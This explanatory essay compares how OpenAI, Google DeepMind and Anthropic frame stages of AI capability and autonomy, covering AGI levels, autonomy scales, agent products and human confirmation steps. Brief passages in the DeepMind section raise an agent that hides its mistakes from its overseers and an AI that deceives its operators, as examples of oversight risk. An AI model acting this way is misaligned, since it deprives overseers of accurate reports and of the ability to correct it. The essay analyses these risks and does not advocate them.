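In an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025 (summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold*), Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would call each of "our five levels" AGI. The levels were meant to give "more specific grounding" on progress than asking whether something is AGI. Altman went on to discuss ARC-AGI, a reasoning challenge that, unlike the levels, had a published pass mark. A forthcoming OpenAI model had scored 87.5%, above the 85% needed to pass.

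This appears to be the last clear public use of the scheme by an OpenAI executive. The company kept the idea that agents come after reasoners but stopped numbering the levels. That same month, according to TIME, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. In February, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a joint venture, and SoftBank (2025) said that the reasoning models of 2024 would "evolve into agents" in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025) reported that Altman called agents the "next evolution beyond ChatGPT". At DevDay in October 2025, VentureBeat reported, Altman described a move from systems people can ask anything to systems they can ask to do anything.

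All of this fits a step from level 2 to level 3. Within three months of unveiling the list, OpenAI announced that it had reached level 2. It then spent 2025 selling agents, but it does not seem to have prominently announced reaching level 3 or level 4, although someone at the company may have said so in passing. This omission is odd because the scheme was meant to track progress.

### The plan of June 2026

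On 8 June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan that doesn't mention the levels. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set three goals for the company:

- to build an automated AI researcher
- to accelerate the economy, through faster scientific progress and higher productivity, while sharing the gains widely
- to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI"

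The plan divides OpenAI's history into three phases that describe the company and its business. OpenAI first did research towards AGI, then also became a product company, and is now entering a third phase in which it wants to make advanced AI abundant, cheap and easy enough for everybody to use. OpenAI could make a lot of progress in this phase by lowering prices, with no change in how independently its systems work.

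Only the automated researcher resembles one of the 2024 levels. It combines the invention of level 4 with the long independent work that Bloomberg described at level 3, and narrows both to AI research. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". "Significant fraction" is vague, but outsiders could at least ask OpenAI for a number. This goal is more modest than Altman's 2024 milestone, because the system doesn't have to outperform OpenAI's staff.

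None of the levels corresponds to a faster economy, because that is a change in the world that many tool-like systems could bring about together. The personal AGI goal is mostly about access. The plan doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear what everyone would get, or whether it would act for them or mainly advise them.

The 2026 plan contrasts most sharply with level 5. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to set direction and decide what is worth doing. This is compatible with the levels, because level 5 describes what an AI system *can* do, and OpenAI could build such a system and still want people to run organisations. But the 2026 plan gives people a permanent role that the 2024 document doesn't mention. The plan is a statement of intent, published when OpenAI had good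 reason to reassure the public, and it doesn't show how much work the company will leave to people. Altman and Pachocki also expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, which would make their plan depend heavily on its most automated part.

OpenAI had apparently stopped using the levels in public by 2026, though it has not announced that it has dropped them, and staff may still use them internally. When the company released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) doesn't mention the levels. The release would have been an obvious occasion to use them, because Astra was both an agent and an innovator by the wording of the 2024 document. It booked a tennis court in a demonstration while doing other work, and it had helped improve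 a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

Brockman said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's president was now using the term that Altman had wanted the levels to replace, and using it less precisely than before.

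The Enlightened Spectator gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's changing language about AGI. The company may have honestly revised a rough idea as the technology developed, or it may have kept its terms vague because that helped it with investors and regulators. The history of the levels fits either explanation. A company revising in good faith could easily have explained why it stopped using them, but companies often abandon internal schemes without explanation.

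In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different set of steps, based on capability more than autonomy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

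## How does Google DeepMind separate capability from autonomy?

OpenAI's list puts conversing, taking actions and inventing things on one scale. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already proposed separate scales for how capable a system is and how independently people let it work. Morris and colleagues first published these scales in a paper in November 2023, eight months before OpenAI showed its staff the five levels. They presented the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The fourth level of performance is now called "exceptional", though older articles call it "virtuoso".

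### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI and settled on six principles for a better one. One principle is to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. Another is to count what a system could do in a test, even if it hasn't been released. A system used only by a few researchers inside a company could therefore qualify. If the definition required release, legal and social obstacles could keep a system from counting as AGI even when the technology was ready.

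Google DeepMind's capability scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
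| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

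The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, to be competent at writing English, a system has to write at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in it. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Many older definitions of AGI roughly match competent AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at exceptional AGI.

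A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks and scores at the 97th percentile for translation, the 95th for coding and the 92nd for summarising reports. On the other seven, which include checking facts and planning a project, it does better than an unskilled person but stays below the 50th percentile. It is expert at three tasks and emerging at seven, so it counts as an emerging AGI. If the seven weaker scores average 34, the average of all ten is 52, so rating the system by its average would wrongly make it competent. Its rating would rise if it reached the 50th percentile on the seven weak tasks, but not if it only became superhuman at translation.

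Morris and colleagues judged that, as of September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them as emerging AGI.

Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or define "most". They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. An outsider can challenge a claim to competent AGI by finding ordinary tasks that the system does badly, which is more than OpenAI's levels allow. Confirming such a claim is much harder until people agree on the tasks.

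Another weakness is that generality has only two values. Lassiter and Bent report that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels instead. Under the original scheme, a system expert at three of the ten tasks and one expert at five could both be emerging AGIs, although the second is more useful.

### How uneven are real systems?

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure this unevenness, which researchers call jaggedness. (This Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind.) They convert each test score x into a distance from the human average μ, measured in human standard deviations σ:

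z = (x − μ) / σ

Each z-score is limited to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme score can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a system's z-scores, so a system that beats people by the same margin on every test has an index of zero. With two tests, the index is half the difference between the two z-scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
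|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in roughly the top 3% of human experts in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. Its successor did better at both, and the gap between them was smaller. Two tests are far too few to rate a model, and the paper uses them only to illustrate the method.

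Unevenness matters for autonomy because a plan often needs several abilities at once. An agent might find sales data and write code very well but be unable to read charts, so the bicycle manager would have to step in whenever a chart appeared. A more even system with the same average ability might finish the report alone. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may keep depending on people, though they say the idea still needs testing.

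### Six levels of autonomy

The second scale in the 2023 paper describes how a person and an AI system share a task. For each level, Morris and colleagues estimate which capabilities make it possible or likely, and give examples of the risks it brings.

| Level | Who does what | Possible with | Likely with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Not applicable | Not applicable | Existing risks |
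| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and AI does routine parts | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow AI, emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI are equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow AI, competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
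| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does parts of the task | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert AGI | "Societal-scale ennui", mass job losses, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | No estimate | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A grammar checker counts as a tool, a language model that summarises documents as a consultant, and a chess program that someone trains with as a collaborator. Misalignment, a risk at autonomy level 5, means that a system pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend.

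Some of the names are confusing because "Expert" is a level on both scales and "agent" means only a fully autonomous system, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. A tool-like system could be at autonomy level 1 or 2, since a level 2 "consultant" also waits for a request.

Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy when people could, or probably would, successfully deploy and adopt the system at that level. The table is therefore partly a forecast about users. It generally sets higher capability requirements for narrow systems than for general ones because general systems are uneven. An emerging AGI may already be competent or expert at a few tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those.

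### Why give a capable system little autonomy?

The paper's central claim is that capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". The table lists autonomy level 4 as likely for an expert AGI, but organisations with access to the same system could choose different levels. A bank might let it lead routine account checks at level 4. A hospital might use it at level 2, for second opinions on scans, and a school might ban it during exams, which is level 0.

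Morris and colleagues give education, enjoyment, assessment and safety as reasons to choose a lower level of autonomy. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, learners would still need to practise, some people would enjoy driving, examiners would want to test drivers, and sensors would sometimes fail. The paper also cites Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who argues that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high level of control.

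The word "unlock" is slightly misleading, because people can still give a system more autonomy than it can handle. According to the table, doing so is just unlikely to succeed.

The distinction also matters for judging risk. According to Morris and colleagues, an expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes than an emerging one but displace more workers, and an exceptional one might be able to deceive its operators. The harm a system can do also depends on its task, interface and users, so a capability rating alone is not enough to decide how to deploy it.

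Google DeepMind researchers were still separating capability from autonomy in February 2026. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) rated results from Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, on one axis for mathematical significance and another for how much of the work the AI did. Aletheia had autonomously solved four open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but they rated three of the solutions as having negligible novelty. They gave a higher rating, "publishable research", to a paper on independence polynomials that mathematicians had worked on with the agent. A ranking by autonomy alone would have placed those three solutions above the paper.

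Their stated goal was to give mathematicians better tools, but they still considered advanced results without human intervention an important milestone, as evidence that a system is reliable. A laboratory can therefore use autonomy as a test even if it doesn't want to remove people from the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has its own six levels of autonomy, also recommends that researchers report autonomy separately from capability.

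### Where the two scales still mix

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels from SAE's driving levels, which they credit with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress. They also kept the numbering, from 0 for no AI to 5 for full autonomy, though the levels' names would have worked without it. They state that a lower level may be better, so a higher number isn't a recommendation. But a reader who sees only the table could easily take it as one, because higher levels generally need more capable systems and the word "unlocked" suggests a reward.

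The autonomy scale also partly reflects capability. Its example of level 4, AI as an expert, is a system that advances science, as in protein folding. AlphaFold is the obvious candidate, but it predicts a structure from a protein sequence that a biologist supplies, and the biologist decides what to do with the result. By the paper's own descriptions, this makes it a consultant. It seems to belong at level 4 only because it is so good at its task.

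The levels also combine who starts a task with who leads it. If you ask an assistant to plan a holiday and it then makes every decision, it acted only when asked, like a consultant, but led the work, like an expert. An assistant that suggests a holiday unprompted and then waits for instructions starts the task but doesn't lead it.

The most serious mixture is at level 5, which covers good behaviour as well as freedom. Morris and colleagues say their definition implicitly requires a fully autonomous system to act in an aligned way without continuous oversight, and to know when to consult people. Suppose a company leaves an agent in charge of a warehouse's orders for a year, and the agent hides its mistakes. Nobody guides the agent or works alongside it, so it isn't at level 3 or 4, but its behaviour rules out level 5. The scale therefore has no place for an unsupervised agent that behaves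 badly, which is the case safety researchers worry about most.

This also weakens the claim that capability unlocks level 5. The capability scale doesn't rate alignment, so a system could perform exceptionally at every task and still be unfit for full autonomy. The paper partly addresses this by including knowing when to ask for help in its definition of generality, but a system might know it should ask and go ahead without asking.

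The table also lists misalignment as a risk of level 5, even though the definition of level 5 excludes it. Read charitably, this means the danger comes from treating a system as level 5 when it isn't.

### Did personal assistants arrive early?

The table's example of a level 5 system is an autonomous AI-powered personal assistant, which it marks as "not yet unlocked" and likely to become possible only with exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The September 2025 revision kept this entry. A year later, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. OpenAI says a Dot can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

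Some of Google DeepMind's own researchers think current models are well short of exceptional AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean competent AGI, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one. OpenAI's president, however, thinks his company has reached AGI. If Dots are level 5 agents and *From AGI to ASI* is right about the models, the 2023 prediction was badly wrong.

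Dots appear to fall short of level 5, at least when they shop, because a person still does part of the task. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot help with purchases. The user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The user has to do this for every purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

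An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, had similar limits. OpenAI made it ask for confirmation before high-impact actions, and on certain websites a "watch mode" required the user to supervise it. OpenAI no longer offers the product and directs customers to a newer one for long tasks, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*.

A Dot might schedule a meeting with nobody checking, which looks more like full autonomy. This fits the 2023 paper, which says an uneven general system can have more autonomy on tasks it does well. An assistant that can safely arrange a meeting alone can't necessarily run somebody's affairs.

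The level 5 prediction hasn't failed, but it was hard to get wrong. Anyone defending it could say that a badly behaved assistant doesn't meet the definition, and that a well-behaved one succeeds because it is strong at particular tasks. The level 4 prediction looks worse. The table lists level 4 as likely only with expert AGI, yet OpenAI already sells assistants that arguably lead much of the work, using models that Genewein and colleagues would place below competent AGI. Dots were only about two months old in early December 2026, too new to call a success. Even so, people probably began handing over everyday tasks earlier than the table implied.

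Steele reports that OpenAI wants to eventually give its agents more control over purchases. If users and card companies came to trust the agents or accepted more mistakes, OpenAI could remove the approval step without improving the model.

### Ten abilities and no autonomy scale

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a newer way to measure progress. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, build on the 2023 levels but leave out the autonomy scale. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

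- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers would give an AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check them. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the testers would work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

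The result is a profile instead of a single rank. It might show that a system beats 95% of people at reasoning and 30% at social cognition. Burnell and colleagues say a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They don't call any of these profiles AGI.

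The new framework also changes the comparison group. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new framework uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that translates French as well as the median translator is at the 50th percentile of the first group. In most countries, it would rank far higher in the second, because most people there can't translate French at all. Genewein and colleagues blur this difference when they equate competent AGI with the median human.

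Although the framework has no autonomy scale, it counts many of the abilities an agent needs. Generation includes using tools and controlling a computer with key presses and mouse movements. Executive functions include setting goals, keeping to them and planning a sequence of actions. Memory includes remembering to do something later. An agent that must get approval before every click could still score highly on all of these, because the tests measure only what it can do.

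Tools make it harder to separate capability from autonomy. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a developer removes a system's web browser, its measured capability may fall along with its autonomy, even though the underlying model is the same.

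The framework also leaves out what a system *tends* to do, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. Burnell and colleagues treat these tendencies as separate and needing their own tests. This improves on the 2023 paper, which made alignment part of the highest level of autonomy. It also means that a company couldn't tell from even a perfect profile whether it could safely leave a system to work alone. Burnell and colleagues say that developers still need to test a system on the work it will do.

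The March paper contains only hypothetical profiles, because many of the necessary tests didn't exist. To get more tests, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes through Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) asked entrants to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These faculties include noticing one's own errors and planning ahead, which are among the abilities a company would most need to check before giving a system more autonomy.

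## How did Google come to present its AI as acting for users?

While Google DeepMind's researchers kept capability and autonomy on separate scales, Google was making action the main theme of its products. On 11 December 2024 it launched Gemini 2.0, the second generation of its main family of AI models, for what it called a "new agentic era". In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described agentic models as ones that understand more about the world around you, think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision".

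Only the last part of this description separates an agent from a tool-like system, since a chess program also thinks several steps ahead. Pichai included supervision in the description, so a system that worked without supervision would have gone beyond what Google was announcing. An "era" is also much less precise than a level, because Pichai gave no test for whether it had begun and no list of later stages.

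### Three prototypes

Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, showed three experimental systems in the same announcement. One of them, Project Astra, was an early version of a general assistant, which testers tried on Android phones. It could hold a conversation, look things up in Google Search and Maps, and remember up to ten minutes of a session. Much of what it did was tool-like, such as answering a question about a building in front of the user.

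Project Mariner acted for the user in the Chrome browser by reading the screen, typing, scrolling and clicking. It completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test of agents on real websites. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate. It could work only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked for a final confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases, so the user still had to pay attention for much of the task.

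The third prototype, Jules, wrote software. It could take a reported problem from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, plan a fix and carry it out, "all under a developer's direction and supervision". Five months later, Google opened Jules to the public for testing and advertised it as "an autonomous agent" that was "not a co-pilot", as quoted in The Letter Two's *Google's Jules Coding Agent Exits Beta, Joins the AI Coding Arms Race* (2025). Jules could already plan and carry out a fix in December, so the change was at least partly in what Google emphasized.

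Mariner changed more in substance. By May 2025 it could work on up to ten tasks at once, more than anyone can watch closely. At December's success rate of 83.5%, a user who started ten independent tasks would expect one or two to fail, and would have about a 16% chance of all ten succeeding (0.835^10). The newer version may well have been more reliable, but supervising it would mostly have meant checking results afterwards rather than watching one tab.

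### The universal assistant

SiliconANGLE's *With a flurry of new model features, Google outlines plan* (2025) reported that Hassabis set out a larger goal on 20 May 2025 at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* describes the goal as an AI that understands the user's situation and can plan and take action "across any device". To build this, Google wanted to turn Gemini into a "world model", meaning a model that can simulate parts of the world to predict the results of an action. Google saw early signs of this ability in Gemini's simulations of natural environments and in robots that had learned to grasp objects.

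Most of this goal doesn't require much autonomy. Suppose somebody's dishwasher is leaking.

| Part of the goal | Tool-like use | Use that needs more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | Identifies the leaking part through a phone camera when asked | Monitors the kitchen and decides when to respond |
| World model | Predicts what will happen if the owner loosens a valve | Compares possible repairs and chooses one to arrange |
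| Planning | Lists the steps of a repair | Changes the plan unasked when a part is out of stock |
| Action across devices | Opens the manual on the owner's laptop when asked | Orders the part, books a plumber and updates the owner's calendar |

A very good world model would be valuable even if the assistant never did anything in the right-hand column. The case for autonomy comes from another of Google's aims, for the assistant to "take care of our mundane admin", because users who had to approve every step would still be doing a fair amount of the admin themselves.

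Google presented the world model as part of its work towards AGI, and the assistant as something the model would make possible. Burnell and colleagues likewise mention universal assistants, along with personalised learning and scientific tools, as applications of a system with all of people's cognitive abilities. On this view, an assistant that acts for people is one use of AGI, and building one isn't the same as reaching AGI.

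### From prototypes to products

By late 2026 two of the three prototypes had closed or were closing, and Google had moved much of what they did into other products.

Google added Astra's video understanding, screen sharing and memory to Gemini Live, the spoken version of its assistant. At first these features mainly helped people ask questions about what they were looking at. In August 2026, *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) announced that Live was "moving beyond conversation" and would let people delegate tasks by voice. Google also planned to release glasses that autumn. They would give spoken help when the wearer asked for it, which is closer to the original Astra.

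Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026. A notice on its website said the technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and directed users to Gemini Agent, a feature for multi-step tasks, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). According to Android Authority, Google likely closed Mariner because agents that look at web pages as images need a lot of computing power and sometimes click on the wrong thing, and because users had taken to agents that can also edit files and write code.

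Hale's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (2026) notes that Jules lasted less than two years. On 29 October 2026, Google announced that it would phase out Jules and move its abilities into Antigravity, a platform for developing software with agents. Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026) reports that Antigravity will be able to run remote tasks in the background. Google had launched Antigravity in November 2025 and expanded it in May 2026, when it also retired an older command-line coding tool for consumers, according to The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026).

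The products that replaced Mariner and Jules can do more than either could, so Google doesn't seem to have been retreating from agents when it closed them. But it seems to have announced the agentic era before its agents worked well enough for most people. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind more or less conceded this in Sequoia Capital's interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, saying that the talk of agents around Gemini 2.0 had been "a little bit early" and was becoming true with Gemini 3.5.

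Google released Gemini 3.5 at Google I/O in May 2026. There, in *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) declared an "agentic Gemini era" and introduced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs on Google's servers around the clock, even when the user's laptop is closed. Spark acts "under your direction", whereas the agentic models of 2024 acted "with your supervision". Supervising work usually involves checking it along the way, while directing it may only involve giving instructions at the start. The newer word suits a product that works while its user is asleep, though one word is too little to show a change of policy.

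Google's marketing also began to rank agents above tools. On a page about the Gemini app, Google says that one feature's "proactive action" makes it "a true AI agent rather than just a conversational tool", unlike chatbots that wait for a prompt. In *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force*, Gholami (2026) made a milder claim to business customers, that companies need autonomous agents as well as AI that answers questions.

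### When Spark has to ask

Spark has much less freedom than "24/7 agent" might suggest. Google says in an undated help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, that it designed Spark to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, buys something or submits a web form. Spark also asks before every task that involves browsing the web and before it edits a shared document.

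Suppose you ask Spark to book a restaurant table and email the details to two friends. It first asks whether it may browse, and shows you a plan listing the websites it intends to use. It finds a table, then asks again before it submits the booking form. If the restaurant's site requires a password, Spark may pause until you take control of the browser and sign in yourself. It also asks before it sends the email, so it could interrupt you four times during a task that might take a person five minutes.

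Scheduled tasks are harder to supervise. Google warns that if one runs while you are offline, you may not be able to stop Spark from doing something you didn't intend, and it advises people not to schedule anything sensitive. It also says its safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk, and that the most important safeguard is the user's active supervision. Google therefore still includes the supervision that Pichai included in 2024, but more prominently in the help page than in the launch speech.

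Other Google agents let people approve actions in bulk. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains that the user reviews a list of planned tasks and can confirm or decline each one, or tap "Confirm all". Antigravity collects requests from many agents in an inbox. In a talk for AI Engineer, the platform's product engineering lead gave the example of terminal commands, which are typed instructions that can, for instance, delete files. A developer should approve some of these, and can do so with one click. This makes it practical to run many agents, but also easy to approve something without reading it.

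Spark partly follows the advice of Morris and colleagues to choose a level of autonomy for each use. It can search and summarise your emails without asking each time, but it must ask before buying a train ticket, even though the same model does both. Most of the actions that Google requires users to confirm are ones where a mistake would cost money, affect someone else or be hard to undo.

But Morris and colleagues also gave learning and enjoyment as reasons to keep a person involved, and confirmation steps don't protect either. A student who needs practice at organising sources, or someone who likes planning holidays, has to decide not to use the agent. Google also largely leaves users to judge how serious a mistake would be, telling them to be "extra watchful" with important tasks. Many will know this better than Google does, but they may know much less about how the agent tends to fail.

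### What the Gemini 4 launches said about agents

Google released its fourth generation of Gemini models in the autumn of 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the first of them as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of a later company post, Google's engineers submitted over 35% more code produced with agents when they used Argon in Antigravity, and reversed nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome team used Argon to finish months of restructuring in weeks.

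The fall in reversals is the more useful of the two figures because engineers reverse a change when something is wrong with it, whereas they might submit more agent-written code simply because they delegate more. Neither figure shows how much time people spent reviewing the code. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google had described agents doing engineering work with Argon, with sensitive changes still going through testing and human review.

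Google made a more direct claim about autonomy for its next model, Carbon. It said its teams had "seen Carbon run for days", continuing through failed approaches as it diagnosed bugs and wrote fixes. This is impressive because finding bugs in a large program is hard, but Google reported only Carbon's running time. The claim would mean more if Google had also said how long a skilled engineer would have needed for the same work.

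Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was more restrained. It found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. It also found that parts of that work were becoming automated but people remained involved.

Google doesn't promote every model for its ability to work independently. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted November's model for its top-level intelligence in coding and analysis at a lower cost. Twelve days later, *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026) introduced an interview with the head of Antigravity about how autonomous agents and Gemini 4 were changing the profession.

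### Google's other AI

Google released GenCast, a weather prediction model, in the same month it announced the agentic era, and *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2024) covers both GenCast and Gemini 2.0. GenCast produces forecasts, and a meteorologist decides whether to issue a storm warning. Google could make GenCast's forecasts or AlphaFold's protein structures far more accurate without making either model more autonomous. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page describes Gemini with the words "Build intelligent agents" but also lists separate models that make video, music and images on request.

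Agents and specialised models can also help each other. Google used Argon, a general model, to rewrite an internal version of AlphaQubit, a specialised model that detects errors in quantum computers, so that it ran almost twice as fast.

Google's most widely used AI is also tool-like. In May 2026, Pichai reported that AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users. At the time, Spark was about to open, but only to US subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan.

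In the same speech, Pichai called stories of how people use AI "the best measure of progress". His second indicator was the number of tokens, the small units of text and other data that models process. Google's monthly total had risen from about 480 trillion to over 3.2 quadrillion in a year. Token counts don't measure capability or autonomy, but an agent that works for hours uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. The total would therefore rise if people switched from tools to agents, even if they got no more done.

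## How do Anthropic and other companies describe stages of independence?

In February 2025, about ten weeks after Google announced its agentic era, Anthropic introduced a new model and its first coding agent in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. The announcement ends with a timeline of three stages, in which Claude assists in 2024, collaborates in 2025 and pioneers in 2027, with no entry for 2026. Outsiders can, at least in principle, check Anthropic's progress against these dates, which OpenAI's five levels lacked.

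### From assisting to pioneering

Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet* paraphrases the 2024 stage as Claude helping people do their current work better. In the 2025 stage, Claude would do "hours of independent work for you" and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*, work at the level of a human expert. By 2027, it would find "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems that would have taken teams years to achieve".

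The bicycle maker from the earlier example could use Claude at all three stages.

| Stage | Independent work | Size of the problem | Human role | At the bicycle maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assists (2024) | None mentioned | Work the person already does | Does the work, with help | Claude improves a paragraph of the market report |
| Collaborates (2025) | Hours | A job for an expert | Hands over a task | Claude writes the report |
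| Pioneers (2027) | None mentioned | Years of work for a team | Not specified | Claude invents a much better battery |

The last stage of the timeline uses a different measure. "Hours of independent work" describes how much Claude does by itself, although the hours could be its running time or the time a person would need. "Years" describes only how hard the problem is for people. Claude could be a pioneer by answering one question in an afternoon, even if a person chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. The last stage is therefore mainly about capability, although it comes after "collaborates" and so looks like a further step in independence.

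Claude Code, which Anthropic launched that day, was at the cautious end of collaboration. Anthropic called it "an active collaborator" that kept the user "in the loop at every step". In early tests, it finished in one pass tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

### The "country of geniuses", property by property

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already described an endpoint in more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined "powerful AI" by a list of properties and summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

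| Property | What it requires | Is it about autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels | No |
| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet | Only indirectly, because it makes action possible |
| Long tasks | Does tasks of hours, days or weeks autonomously, asking for clarification when necessary | Yes |
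| Physical reach | No body, but able to control existing robots and laboratory equipment | Only indirectly |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | No |
| Coordination | Copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people do | No; here "independently" means independently of each other |

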